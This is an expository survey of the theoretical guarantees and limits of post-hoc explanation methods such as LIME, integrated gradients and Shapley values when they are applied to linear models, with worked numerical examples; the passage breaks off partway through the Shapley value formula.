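# Provable guarantees for explanations of linear models, and their limits

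## Linear models, explanation methods and the properties to prove

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of predictive models understandable to people. Much of the field consists of post-hoc explanation methods, which take a trained model and one input, probe the model around that input, and return an account of why it gave that output. Such explanations can help people catch a model's mistakes. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, recall a model of pneumonia deaths that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, probably because hospitals treated those patients fastest. An explanation showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk could have alerted doctors before anyone relied on the model.

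Explanations can be wrong, and for a large neural network nobody has the correct explanation to check them against. But for a linear model, we can inspect the weights, derive what an explanation method will return, and compare that with what the model computes. There is a small theoretical literature on this comparison.

### The linear score

A linear model multiplies each feature x_j of an input by a fixed weight w_j, sums the products and adds a constant b, the intercept. The result, w·x + b, is the linear score. A linear classifier outputs class 1 when the score is at least 0 and class 0 otherwise. Some authors instead write the condition for class 1 as w·x ≥ t, where the threshold t equals −b.

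Logistic regression is a linear classifier that also outputs a probability. It applies the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to the score z to get the probability p of class 1. Since σ(0) = 1/2 and σ increases with z, p crosses one half exactly where the score crosses zero, so the decision depends only on the sign of the score. Doubling every weight and the intercept would push the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing any decision.

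Running the function backwards gives the quantity that makes proofs easy. From the formula, p/(1 − p) = e^z, so log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b. The left side is the log-odds of class 1, and it splits into one term w_j x_j per feature plus the intercept. The probability has no such split. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, illustrate this with a logistic regression on two yes/no inputs, meant to learn the logical AND, with both weights at 0.422 and an intercept of 0.69. For the input (1, 0) the log-odds are 0.69 + 0.422 + 0, about 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. Feature 1 contributes 0.422 and feature 2 contributes nothing, although their weights are equal. (With the intercept as printed, the model favours class 1 on all four inputs and so has not learned AND, but the arithmetic of the split stands.)

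### A five-feature example

Whether a feature with the value 0 contributes nothing is less obvious than that example suggests. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) uses a model with five yes/no features, coded 1 and 0. The weights are w = (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), the intercept is b = −5, and the input is x = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The weighted sum is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so the linear score is 6 − 5 = 1 and the model outputs class 1. As a logistic regression, the model gives class 1 a probability of about 0.73.

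One way to measure what a feature does for this decision is to flip it and watch the score. The contribution score s_j is the amount by which support for the decision falls when feature j flips:

s_j = w_j · (2x_j − 1) · (2L(x) − 1),

where L(x) is the class, 0 or 1, that the model assigns. The factor 2x_j − 1 equals +1 if the feature is 1 and −1 if it is 0, because flipping a 1 takes w_j out of the sum while flipping a 0 puts w_j in. The last factor reverses the signs when the decision is class 0, where a lower score means more support. Here the decision is class 1, so that factor is 1.

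| Feature | Value x_j | Weight w_j | Product w_j x_j | Linear score after flipping | Contribution score s_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | −4 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

Feature 3 is the instructive row. Its weight is negative, so a 1 there would cost three points, take the score from 1 to −2 and change the class. By being 0 the feature keeps those points in place, and its contribution score of 3 is the second largest of the five. A loan applicant with no earlier default is in the same position: the zero in that column is a reason for approval. Features 2 and 5 work against the decision, since flipping either one raises the score to 2. (Subercaseaux and colleagues print 6 for the weighted sum after flipping feature 2; it is 7.)

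The product w_3 x_3 is nevertheless 0, and both numbers are correct. The product compares the input with one in which every feature is 0, whereas the contribution score compares each feature with its opposite value. Any statement of how much a feature contributed needs a reference point.

### Attributions and rules

Explanation methods return either attributions or rules. An attribution assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. LIME computes these numbers by fitting a simple surrogate model to the original model's outputs near the input, and SHAP by dividing the prediction among the features according to the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A rule is a set of features whose values determine the decision. Anchors, a method from the inventors of LIME, searches for rules that hold with high probability. A sufficient reason, also called an abductive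 explanation or PI-explanation, is a stricter rule whose feature values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are.

For the five-feature input, (5, −1, 3, 2, −1) is an attribution, and "feature 1 is 1, feature 3 is 0, feature 4 is 1" is a rule. The rule is a sufficient reason because features 1 and 4 bring the weighted sum to 7, and features 2 and 5 can lower it by at most 1, so it stays above the threshold of 5.

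The two kinds of explanation answer different questions, as *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) illustrates with two invented loan cases. In the first, a bank approves an applicant, and a strict sufficient reason might have to list six conditions, including account age, citizenship, income and the ratio of debt to income. The conditions on income and the debt ratio might be enough for approval for 98% of the applicants who meet them, and most people can use a short rule with a known error rate. In the second, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. The low debt ratio takes 3 points off the rate and the short credit history adds 11. A rule naming these two features would leave out the size and direction of each influence, which only an attribution gives.

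An attribution also leaves out whether some features would settle the decision by themselves. In the example with contributions 5, 3 and 2, features 1 and 3 would not, because if features 2 and 4 were 0 and feature 5 were 1, the weighted sum would be 4 and the class would change. Seeing this requires the intercept as well as the contributions. Koriche and colleagues combine the two kinds of explanation by using a short weighted sum as the explanation and asking how often the model's output stays the same when that sum does. This allows one feature to make up for another, which a plain rule cannot express.

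### Faithfulness

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe faithfulness, also called correctness or fidelity, as how closely an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They gave 200 people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct and asked them to predict a simulated AI's decisions. Fewer people predicted accurately when correctness was lower, but even fully correct explanations did not reliably produce understanding, since only some participants who received them did well above chance.

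The everyday description of faithfulness is too loose for a theorem. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) complain that authors often don't give it a rigorous mathematical definition. Most guarantees for linear models use one of four precise definitions.

Proportionality requires the attribution of feature j to equal its weight w_j times a factor that does not depend on the weights. The product w_j x_j qualifies, with x_j as the factor. The square of each weight does not, since squaring exaggerates large weights and loses the signs. The factor may differ between features and may be zero, so a proportional attribution can still assign zero to a feature with a large weight. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, the first theoretical analysis of LIME, found that its coefficients are proportional to a linear model's weights, but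 also that some parameter settings make important features vanish.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the reference point. In the five-feature example, the products w_j x_j sum to 6, which is the score of 1 minus the score of −5 at the all-zeros input. The contribution scores sum to 8, which is the score of 1 minus the score of −7 when all five features flip. Both lists are complete but disagree about feature 3, so completeness alone is not enough to choose between them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and list all zeros, the population average and a draw from the training data among the common reference points. They say studies should report their choice because no attribution is free of such assumptions.

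Under the dummy property, a feature that the model ignores should have an attribution of 0 and appear in no rule. A sixth feature with weight 0 in the five-feature model would be one example. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, prove the rule version for an idealised form of Anchors.

For rules, the closest equivalent of faithfulness is precision, the probability that the decision stays the same when a method randomly perturbs everything outside the rule. In a restaurant review that Lopardo and colleagues use, the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" have a precision of 0.97 for the verdict "positive". In the five-feature example, if features 1 and 3 are fixed and the other three are drawn by fair coin flips, seven of the eight outcomes keep class 1, so the precision is 7/8. Precision also depends on how a score of exactly 0 is classified. Lopardo and colleagues assign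 class 1 only when the score is strictly above 0. Under that convention, two of the seven outcomes switch class because they score exactly 0, and the precision drops to 5/8.

### Minimality

A rule that fixes every feature has perfect precision but explains nothing. Short rules are also easier to understand. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological work suggesting that people hold about seven items in short-term memory and can process only four or five interacting variables at once.

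A rule can be short in two formal senses. It is subset-minimal if dropping any one of its features breaks the guarantee, and smallest if no other valid rule has fewer features. Every smallest rule is subset-minimal, but the converse can fail. Take a model that outputs class 1 when 2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 ≥ 2, and an input of all ones. Feature 1 alone forces the decision, and so do features 2 and 3 together. Neither feature in that pair can be dropped, so the pair is subset-minimal but not smallest. The distinction matters for proofs and computing time because checking that no feature can be dropped is usually much easier than ruling out every shorter rule.

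When even the smallest sufficient reason is too long, accepting a small chance of error may allow a shorter explanation. A δ-sufficient reason is a set of features that, when fixed at their values in the input, preserves the decision with probability at least δ if the other features are random. Features 1 and 3 of the five-feature input form a 7/8-sufficient reason.

### Stability

Stability means that a small change causes only a small change in the explanation, so a claim of stability must state what changes. Under stability to the input, two loan applicants whose incomes differ by one dollar should receive almost the same attributions. LIME, which sorts numerical features into bins, gives them identical attributions if both incomes fall in the same bin, but possibly very different ones if a bin boundary lies between them. Under stability to the model, a weight that moves from 5 to 5.01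 because of rounding should barely change the explanation. Under stability to sampling, two runs of a method that uses random numbers should rank the features similarly for the same model and input.

Stability is worth little by itself. A method that returned the same numbers for every model and every input would be perfectly stable. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues accordingly treat robustness and accuracy as separate qualities, and the two can pull against each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a proof, formalised in the proof assistant Lean, that no feature ranking is faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, that is, strongly correlated with one another. ("Complete" there describes a ranking, not a sum of attributions.)

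### Why test explainers on models that need none

A linear model with only a few weights can be understood without LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg, in their second paper on LIME, argue that this is why theory should start with linear models. If a method cannot explain how a simple linear model reached its value for one input, there is little reason to trust its account of what a deep convolutional network detected in an image. They want a minimal proof of correctness for every method, for instance that it recovers the important coefficients of a linear model and ignores the coordinates that the model does not use. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) makes a more modest case for the same approach. It argues that ensuring an explainer behaves as expected is difficult and perhaps impossible on a cutting-edge model, but feasible on simple ones. It adds that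 theorems allow comparisons between explainers that would otherwise have to rest on experiments.

Linear models are a worthwhile test because widely used explanation methods can do badly on them. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues took the log-odds terms of logistic regression and naive Bayes, another transparent classifier, as the true importance scores and compared LIME and SHAP against them on 20 datasets. In some cases the rank correlation was small or negative. SHAP measures a feature relative to its average value rather than zero, so part of its disagreement with w_j x_j may come from the reference point. The best method also depended on the measure, with LIME ahead on cosine and Euclidean similarity and a simpler permutation method ahead on rank correlation.

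There is a deeper dispute about which explanation of a linear model is correct. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, made the argument from simplicity before Garreau and von Luxburg did. They showed that three methods for neural networks, DeConvNet, Guided BackProp and LRP, do not produce the theoretically correct explanation for a linear model, although a linear model is itself a simple neural network. Yet according to Haufe and colleagues, gradient-based methods and LRP return a linear model's weight vector, which Garreau and von Luxburg would accept as correct.

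A linear model can give weight to a feature that is unrelated to the target. Suppose a target Y and a feature X_2 are independent, and a second feature is X_1 = Y − X_2. The model X_1 + X_2 recovers Y exactly, so X_2 has a weight of 1 even though it carries no information about Y on its own. X_2 cancels the noise in X_1, and statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. An attribution of 1 describes the model correctly, but it would be wrong to infer from it that X_2 is related to Y. Haufe and colleagues conclude that even a linear model cannot be interpreted unambiguously without knowledge of the data behind it. Their objection does not affect the theorems about faithfulness to the model, but it limits what anyone can infer from them about the world.

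An explanation method's success on linear models may show little about how well it works on richer ones. A linear model has no interactions between features and has the same slope everywhere, so a method can succeed on it for reasons that don't carry over. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) supports this concern with a theorem about methods, such as SHAP, that are complete and satisfy a linearity condition. Despite their completeness, one cannot conclude that these methods help users do better than random guessing at inferring how a model from a mildly rich class would behave on changed inputs, unless one makes strong extra assumptions.

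A method that misreports a linear model has failed where the correct answer is known, so trusting it on a neural network would take a special argument. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. How well the linear results carry over to other models is partly an empirical question, and the evidence for Anchors is fairly encouraging. On three neural networks, Lopardo and colleagues found that the words Anchors selected overlapped substantially with those their linear theory picks out when partial derivatives replace the weights.

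## LIME on a linear function

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It explains any model by fitting a linear surrogate to the model's outputs, with no access to its internals. When the model is itself linear, the surrogate recovers the model's weights exactly for yes/no features. For numerical features, it does not recover them even approximately in the default settings, because LIME first sorts the feature values into bins.

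### Yes/no features

To explain one input, LIME generates altered copies of it, 5,000 by default for tabular data. According to LIME's documentation, it redraws each yes/no feature at random, with the frequencies found in the training data. It then describes each copy by a row of indicators, where z_j is 1 if feature j has the same value as in the input and 0 if it does not. Next, it runs the model on the copies and gives each copy a weight that falls with the number of changed features. Finally, it fits a linear function of the indicators to the model's outputs by weighted least squares, choosing the intercept and coefficients with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors, and returns the coefficients as the explanation.

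For the five-feature example, with its linear score as the output to explain, two lines are enough to find them:

Feature j adds w_j x_j to the score if it keeps its value and w_j (1 − x_j) if it flips, a difference of w_j (2x_j − 1).

The score of any copy is therefore −7 + 5z_1 − z_2 + 3z_3 + 2z_4 − z_5, where −7 is the score with all five features flipped.

The second line is a linear function of the indicators, so the surrogate can match it without error, and least squares returns (5, −1, 3, 2, −1). These are the contribution scores s_j. The weights on the copies make no difference, and neither does the random draw, provided that the copies vary enough to determine the five coefficients and the intercept. A feature with weight 0 gets exactly 0. The explanation is also complete, with the fully flipped input as its reference point. (For an input in class 0, LIME's coefficients for the class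 1 score have the opposite sign to s_j.)

According to LIME's documentation, users should supply a classifier's probabilities, but these are not a sum of one term per feature, so the result holds only if the user supplies the log-odds instead. LIME also fits its surrogate by ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. With 5,000 copies and evenly split training data, the penalty shrinks the coefficient of 5 to about 4.99. Gaps in the training data can cause larger errors. If no applicant in a bank's records had an earlier default, LIME would never flip that feature, and the feature's coefficient would be 0 even if a default would change the decision.

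### Numerical features

A numerical feature has no opposite value, so LIME turns it into a yes/no question about whether the value lies in the same range as the input's. Garreau and von Luxburg, in their second paper on LIME, set out the default procedure:

1. LIME cuts the training values of each feature into four bins that hold a quarter of the data each, and records the mean and standard deviation in every bin.
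2. For each copy and each feature, it picks one of the four bins with equal probability. It then draws a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
3. The indicator z_j is 1 if the chosen bin is the one that contains the input's value.
4. A copy with m features outside the input's bins gets the weight exp(−m/(2ν²)), where ν is a setting called the bandwidth.
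5. LIME fits the surrogate to the indicators as before.

The result reads like "income between 30,000 and 45,000: +0.2", and the appeal of this format is the reason for the bins.

LIME's default weights are only weakly local. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default bandwidth ν as √(0.75d) for d features, while LIME's documentation gives 0.75√d. The copies cover the whole range of the training data. With ten features, the first formula makes ν² equal to 7.5, so a copy that shares none of the input's bins still has a weight of 0.51, compared with 1 for a copy that shares all of them.

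### The coefficient as a gap between means

Garreau and von Luxburg first proved what LIME returns for a linear model in a simplified setting. In their 2020 analysis, the copies follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every feature, the bins are the exact quantiles of that distribution, and the weights depend on the actual distance between copy and input. As the number of copies grows, coefficient j approaches

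−w_j θ_j / (α_j (1 − α_j)).

Weighting the copies by distance produces a new normal distribution, centred between the data's mean and the input. Under this distribution, α_j is the probability that feature j falls in the input's bin, and −θ_j/α_j is the feature's mean inside that bin minus its mean under the whole distribution. The formula then becomes w_j times the feature's mean inside the bin minus its mean outside, with the subtraction done first.

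The second paper covers the default implementation, with any choice of bins. There the coefficient approaches

w_j · (1/(p − 1)) · Σ_b (m_* − m_b),

where p is the number of bins, m_* is the mean of the sampled values in the input's bin, and the sum runs over the means m_b of the other bins. In words, coefficient j is w_j times the average gap between the mean of the input's bin and the means of the others.

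LIME draws the features independently of one another, so the other features contribute the same amount on average whether or not feature j falls in the input's bin. The coefficient for feature j is then the average score of the copies inside the bin minus the average score of those outside, and only the average of w_j x_j differs between the two groups.

LIME therefore satisfies proportionality, but it can still rank features in the wrong order because the factor varies between them. Suppose two features are uniform on [−10, 10], with weights 1 and 2, and the input values are 6 and 4. Relative to the average input, they add 6 and 8 to the score, so the second feature matters more. With four bins, 6 lies in the outermost bin, where the factor is 10, and 4 lies in the next one, where the factor is 3.33. LIME's coefficients are then 10 and 6.67, so it ranks the first feature higher.

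### How a feature disappears

The average gap can be zero. Suppose a feature's training data is uniform on [−10, 10] and the input has x_j = 1. The truncated normal distributions are symmetric within their bins, so each bin's mean is its midpoint.

| Bins | Bin containing 1 | Its mean | Means of the other bins | Average gap | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −7.5, −2.5, 7.5 | (10 + 5 − 5)/3 | 3.33 w_j |
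| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 | −8, −4, 4, 8 | (8 + 4 − 4 − 8)/4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 to 2 | 1 | −9, −7, −5, −3, −1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 10/9 | 1.11 w_j |

With five bins the coefficient is 0 whatever the feature's weight, even if the weight is 1,000. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed the effect on a linear model with ten features and uniform data. Over 100 runs with 5,000 copies each, switching from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero. They regard this as a defect because changing the discretization should not remove a meaningful feature from the explanation.

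An even number of bins, such as LIME's quartiles or deciles, prevents false zero coefficients only when the data are symmetric. Suppose that waiting times in a training set have quartile means of 1, 2, 5 and 12 minutes. The other three means average (1 + 2 + 12)/3 = 5, which equals the third quartile's mean, so waiting time gets a coefficient of 0 for every input in that quartile under the default settings. Skewed data are common, and the user cannot tell such a feature from one that the model ignores.

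### Properties beyond the linear case

The second paper also contains guarantees for any model whose outputs are bounded on the region that the bins cover. These guarantees hold in the limit of many copies. They assume that LIME applies no penalty or feature selection and that the input lies within the range of the training data.

One is the dummy property, although in a single run an unused feature gets a small random number instead of 0.

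LIME's explanations are also stable to changes in the model. If two models differ by at most some amount everywhere in the region, their explanations differ by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. The multiple is √(d(9d + 4p²)) · e^(1/(2ν²))/(p − 1), which is about 14 for ten features, four bins and ν² = 7.5. In a linear model with four bins and x_j = 1, raising a weight from 5 to 5.01 raises its LIME coefficient from 16.67 to 16.70.

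LIME's explanations are much less consistently stable to changes in the input, because the sampling depends on the input only through its bins. In the four-bin example, the coefficient is −3.33 w_j for a value just below 0 and +3.33 w_j for a value just above 0, although the model's score barely changes. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps may explain the instability other researchers had observed in LIME.

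LIME also can't satisfy completeness, because it gives every input in a bin the same explanation. For a linear model, the surrogate's intercept and coefficients add up to the model's score at the bin means. If x_j = 1 and the bin runs from 0 to 5, feature j contributes 2.5 w_j to the surrogate but w_j to the model. More bins would narrow the discrepancy. The first paper shows similarly that, in its simplified setting, the surrogate's error at the input generally stays away from zero however many copies LIME draws.

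### The bandwidth

Garreau and von Luxburg's two papers give different answers about the bandwidth, because they use different weights.

Tabular LIME weights samples by their distance to the input, and the choice of bandwidth ν can make a feature's coefficient zero. For a feature with standard normal data and an input value of 0.5, in the quartile bin from 0 to 0.674, the coefficient is about 0.13 w_j at ν = 1, 0 at ν = 0.69, and about −0.19 w_j at ν = 0.4, where w_j is the feature's coefficient in the linear function. The sign changes because a small bandwidth concentrates the weight near 0.5, in the upper half of the bin. Most of the weight outside the bin then lies just above it, so the mean outside exceeds the mean inside. Garreau and von Luxburg show a coefficient disappearing in this way with the function 10x_1 − 10x_2. At ν = 1 the two LIME coefficients are about 11.4 and −4.1, already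 far from equal in size, and at ν = 0.53 the second disappears while the first remains.

In the default implementation, a copy's weight depends only on how many of its features have left their bins. When feature j leaves its bin, the copy's weight is multiplied by the same factor whichever bin the feature moves to, and this factor cancels in the average. The limiting coefficient for a linear model therefore does not depend on the bandwidth. For other models, the coefficient can depend on the bandwidth. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on a kernel regression, a smooth non-linear model, trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the bandwidth grew.

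They also write that every coefficient goes to zero as the bandwidth shrinks, which contradicts their own formula for linear models, since it contains no bandwidth. In practice the coefficients do shrink, but because of the ridge penalty. With ten features and a bandwidth of 0.25, the 5,000 copies have an expected total weight of about 0.005, against a penalty constant of 1, so the penalty dominates the fit. Their advice to use a large bandwidth is therefore sound, and the default for tabular data is large enough.

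### How many copies LIME needs

The formulas describe the limit of infinitely many copies, so their practical value depends on how close the default of 5,000 copies comes to it. The theorem in the second paper gives a number of copies sufficient to keep the total error to at most 0.1 with a failure probability of 0.05. For ten features, four bins, ν² = 7.5 and a model with outputs between −1 and 1, that number is about 1.5 × 10^20, some 30,000 trillion times the default.

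LIME does much better in experiments than the bound guarantees. Garreau and von Luxburg ran it 100 times with 5,000 copies on linear models with 10 and 20 features, and the averages matched the formula. The bound is loose because it must hold for every model with outputs in that range and because the proof adds up worst cases at each step.

The central limit theorem gives a more realistic estimate. Suppose ten features with uniform data on [−10, 10] all have the same weight w and the value 1. Each coefficient should be 3.33w, and with 5,000 copies it varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.55w. This is precise enough to get the sign right, but the ranking of these ten equally important features is random in each run. Halving this standard deviation takes four times as many copies.

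In the same example, the theorem guarantees little even with 10^20 copies. To keep this model's outputs between −1 and 1, w must be 0.01. The ten coefficients are then 0.033 each and their vector has length 0.105, so the permitted error of 0.1 is almost as large as the whole explanation. A few hundred copies would be enough to reach that accuracy, so the useful part of the theorem is the limit it gives for the coefficients.

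All of this sampling error comes from the bins. Each indicator records only whether a value is in the input's bin, and the rest of the variation in that value acts as noise in the fit. With yes/no features, the indicators capture all of the variation, so a linear score has no sampling error.

### Text and images

LIME for text deletes words at random and fits a surrogate to indicators of which words remain. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) studied a linear model on TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in a document but rare in the collection. They found that LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately the model's weight for that word times its TF-IDF value times 1.36. The factor exceeds 1 because the model rescales each document's TF-IDF vector to length 1, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest.

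The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth ν and a document in which no word dominates. In experiments at the default bandwidth of 0.25, the formula still matched well for a document with 29 distinct words. The accompanying bound on the sample size is too large to be useful at that bandwidth, because it contains the factor e^(10/ν²), which is about 10^69. Mardaoui and Garreau also found that the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth near 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

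Text LIME only deletes words, so a word missing from the document gets no coefficient, even if its absence supports the decision. The tabular version for yes/no features does not have this limitation. In the five-feature example, it gives a coefficient of 3 to the third feature, which supports the decision by being 0. If the features marked the presence of words, text LIME would omit the third feature.

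For images, LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are small patches of similar colour, and switches each one on or off by a fair coin flip. It fills a switched-off superpixel with its mean colour, or with a colour that the user picks. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that for a linear model the coefficient of a superpixel is

Σ_u λ_u (ξ_u − r_u),

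where the sum runs over the pixels u in the superpixel, λ_u is the pixel's weight, ξ_u its value and r_u its replacement. The bandwidth again plays no role.

As in the yes/no case, switching a superpixel on adds a fixed amount to the score, so the surrogate fits exactly. The coefficients add up to the difference between the score of the image and the score of the replacement image. The explanation is faithful to that comparison, but the user may have a different one in mind. For example, if a model adds up the brightness of all pixels with equal weights, replacing a superpixel by its mean colour leaves the total brightness unchanged, so every coefficient is 0 under the default replacement. With black as the replacement, each superpixel's coefficient is proportional to its total brightness.

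### Variants with more stable explanations

Most work on improving LIME has tried to reduce the variation in its explanations between runs. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data and explained the same prediction 100 times, each time using 1,000 perturbed copies and selecting the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently. *OptiLIME* (2020) also identifies the random sampling step as the main cause of the variation.

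S-LIME uses a statistical test to choose the number of copies. It adds features to the surrogate one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate does not yet account for. At each step it compares the two leading candidates and uses the central limit theorem to estimate whether a fresh sample would rank them in the same order. If the evidence is too weak, it draws more copies and starts again. For example, if the test statistic is 0.5 and 95% confidence requires 1.645, the sample must grow by a factor of (1.645/0.5)², or about 11.

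The guarantee is approximate because it relies on large samples. In the version that Zhou and colleagues tested, it covers only the top two candidates at each step. It also fails when two features have equal influence, because no sample is large enough to determine their order, and S-LIME stops at a preset maximum. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a locally linear model with two equal coefficients, and the ten equal features above are another.

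In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) trace the instability of image explanations to tiny weights. With a bandwidth of 0.25 and weights based on the number of missing superpixels, a copy with 10 of its 20 superpixels missing has a weight of about 10^(−70). The ridge penalty then dominates and pushes the explanation towards zero. They fix this by building the weights into the sampling, so that LIME draws nearby images more often and weights all copies equally. They prove that the new version has the same limit as the original, and that a number of copies polynomial in the number of superpixels is enough to approach it. Their corresponding bound for the original LIME is exponential.

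Both bounds give a sufficient number of copies, so comparing them does not prove that the original needs exponentially many. Garreau and Mardaoui's bound for unpenalised image LIME is polynomial in the number of superpixels. The difference comes partly from the weights. LIME's documentation gives cosine distance as the default for images, and under that distance an image missing half its superpixels has a weight of about 0.5.

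GLIME's experimental gains also need careful interpretation. On ImageNet photographs at a bandwidth of 0.25, Tan and colleagues found that the most important superpixels in two runs of LIME overlapped by only about 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, even with more than 2,000 copies. GLIME was stable with 200 to 400. But its sampling formula keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−16)) at this bandwidth, so with 20 superpixels and 400 copies, fewer than one run in a thousand would contain any altered image. If the experiments followed the formula, the runs agreed because almost all of them used only unaltered copies of the photograph.

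Dropping random sampling removes the variation more directly. DLIME groups the training data by a deterministic clustering method and fits the surrogate to real data points near the input. Repeated runs agree perfectly, but *OptiLIME* notes that the approximation may be poor where the training data are sparse. *ITL-LIME* (2025) adds real examples from a related dataset to make up for scarce data. In one of its comparisons, the measured overlap between repeated runs was 0.79 for standard LIME, 0.97 for S-LIME and 1.00 for both DLIME and ITL-LIME, though no theorem backs these results.

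*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a smooth version of a decision tree and proves that the resulting explanations change continuously with the input, as long as the surrogate stays fixed. However, LIME normally fits a new surrogate for each input, and the tree-based explanations vary more between runs than those from a linear surrogate. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists run-to-run variation and sensitivity to the bandwidth among LIME's limitations.

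Greater stability between runs does not prevent cancellation, because a feature whose bin means balance still has a limiting coefficient of 0. A second version of GLIME avoids this problem by removing the bins. It draws copies from a normal distribution around the input and fits the surrogate to the raw features. On a linear score, its coefficients approach the weights themselves, whatever the input. Users can also switch off the bins in standard LIME. Without bins, however, the explanation loses the readable format that refers to a range of values, and an applicant with a high income gets the same coefficient for income as one with a low income.

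## Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values of a linear score

Without bins, LIME's coefficients for a linear score approach the weights, which are also the score's gradient. The gradient of a function lists its partial derivatives, one per feature, each measuring how fast the output changes when that feature increases and the others stay the same. For w·x + b, the partial derivative for feature j is w_j at every input, so the five-feature model has the gradient (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) at all 32 inputs. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) includes a short proof that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an input, also returns the weights on a linear model.

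The gradient describes the model, and an explanation of one prediction needs the input as well. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05x_1 + 10x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are two investments. The next dollar should go into the second investment, which has the larger weight. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000. (Ancona and colleagues print $1,000 for the second amount, which does not fit their total.)

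These dollar amounts are the gradient times the input, w_j x_j, which is (5, 0, 0, 2, −1) for the five-feature example. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that practitioners regularly inspect these products to debug linear models.

### Integrated gradients

On a neural network, the gradient at the input can miss a feature that clearly matters. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference point x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

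IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

A linear score has the gradient w_j at every point of the line, so

IG_j = w_j (x_j − x′_j).

The attributions add up to w·x − w·x′, the difference between the scores at x and x′, so they are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues typically need 20 to 300 gradient evaluations to approximate the integral for a neural network, but one is enough for a linear score.

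With all zeros as the reference point, integrated gradients reduce to the gradient times the input, so feature 3 again gets 0. If that feature records an earlier loan default, the explanation attributes none of the score to the absence of a default.

Gradient times input also depends on how the modeller codes the data. If the third column recorded "no earlier default", its weight would be 3, its value 1 and its attribution 3, although the model would make the same predictions. Changing units has the same effect. If a model adds 0.9 points per degree Celsius, the product at 20 °C is 18. The same model in Fahrenheit adds 0.5 points per degree, so the product at 68 °F, the same temperature, is 34. Integrated gradients avoid this if the user also converts the reference point. With a reference of 0 °C, or 32 °F, the attribution is 18 in both units, since 0.5 × (68 − 32) = 18.

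On a linear model, several other methods give the same attributions as gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove this for integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, a version of LRP, and occlusion, with all zeros as the reference point. DeepLIFT and LRP pass the output back through a network layer by layer, while occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero. Ancona and colleagues also prove that these attributions have a stronger property than completeness: for any group of features, the attributions add up to the drop in the output when the whole group is set to zero. Features 1 and 4 have attributions of 5 and 2, and setting both to 0 lowers the score by 7, from 1 to −6. None of these methods has this property for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot represent interactions between features.

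### Shapley values

The Shapley value divides the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to predictions under the name SHAP. The players are the features, and a coalition S is a set of features that have their values from the input. Its worth, v(S), is the model's expected output when all other features take random values from a reference distribution. The Shapley value of feature j is a weighted average of what j adds to each coalition without it:

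φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ),

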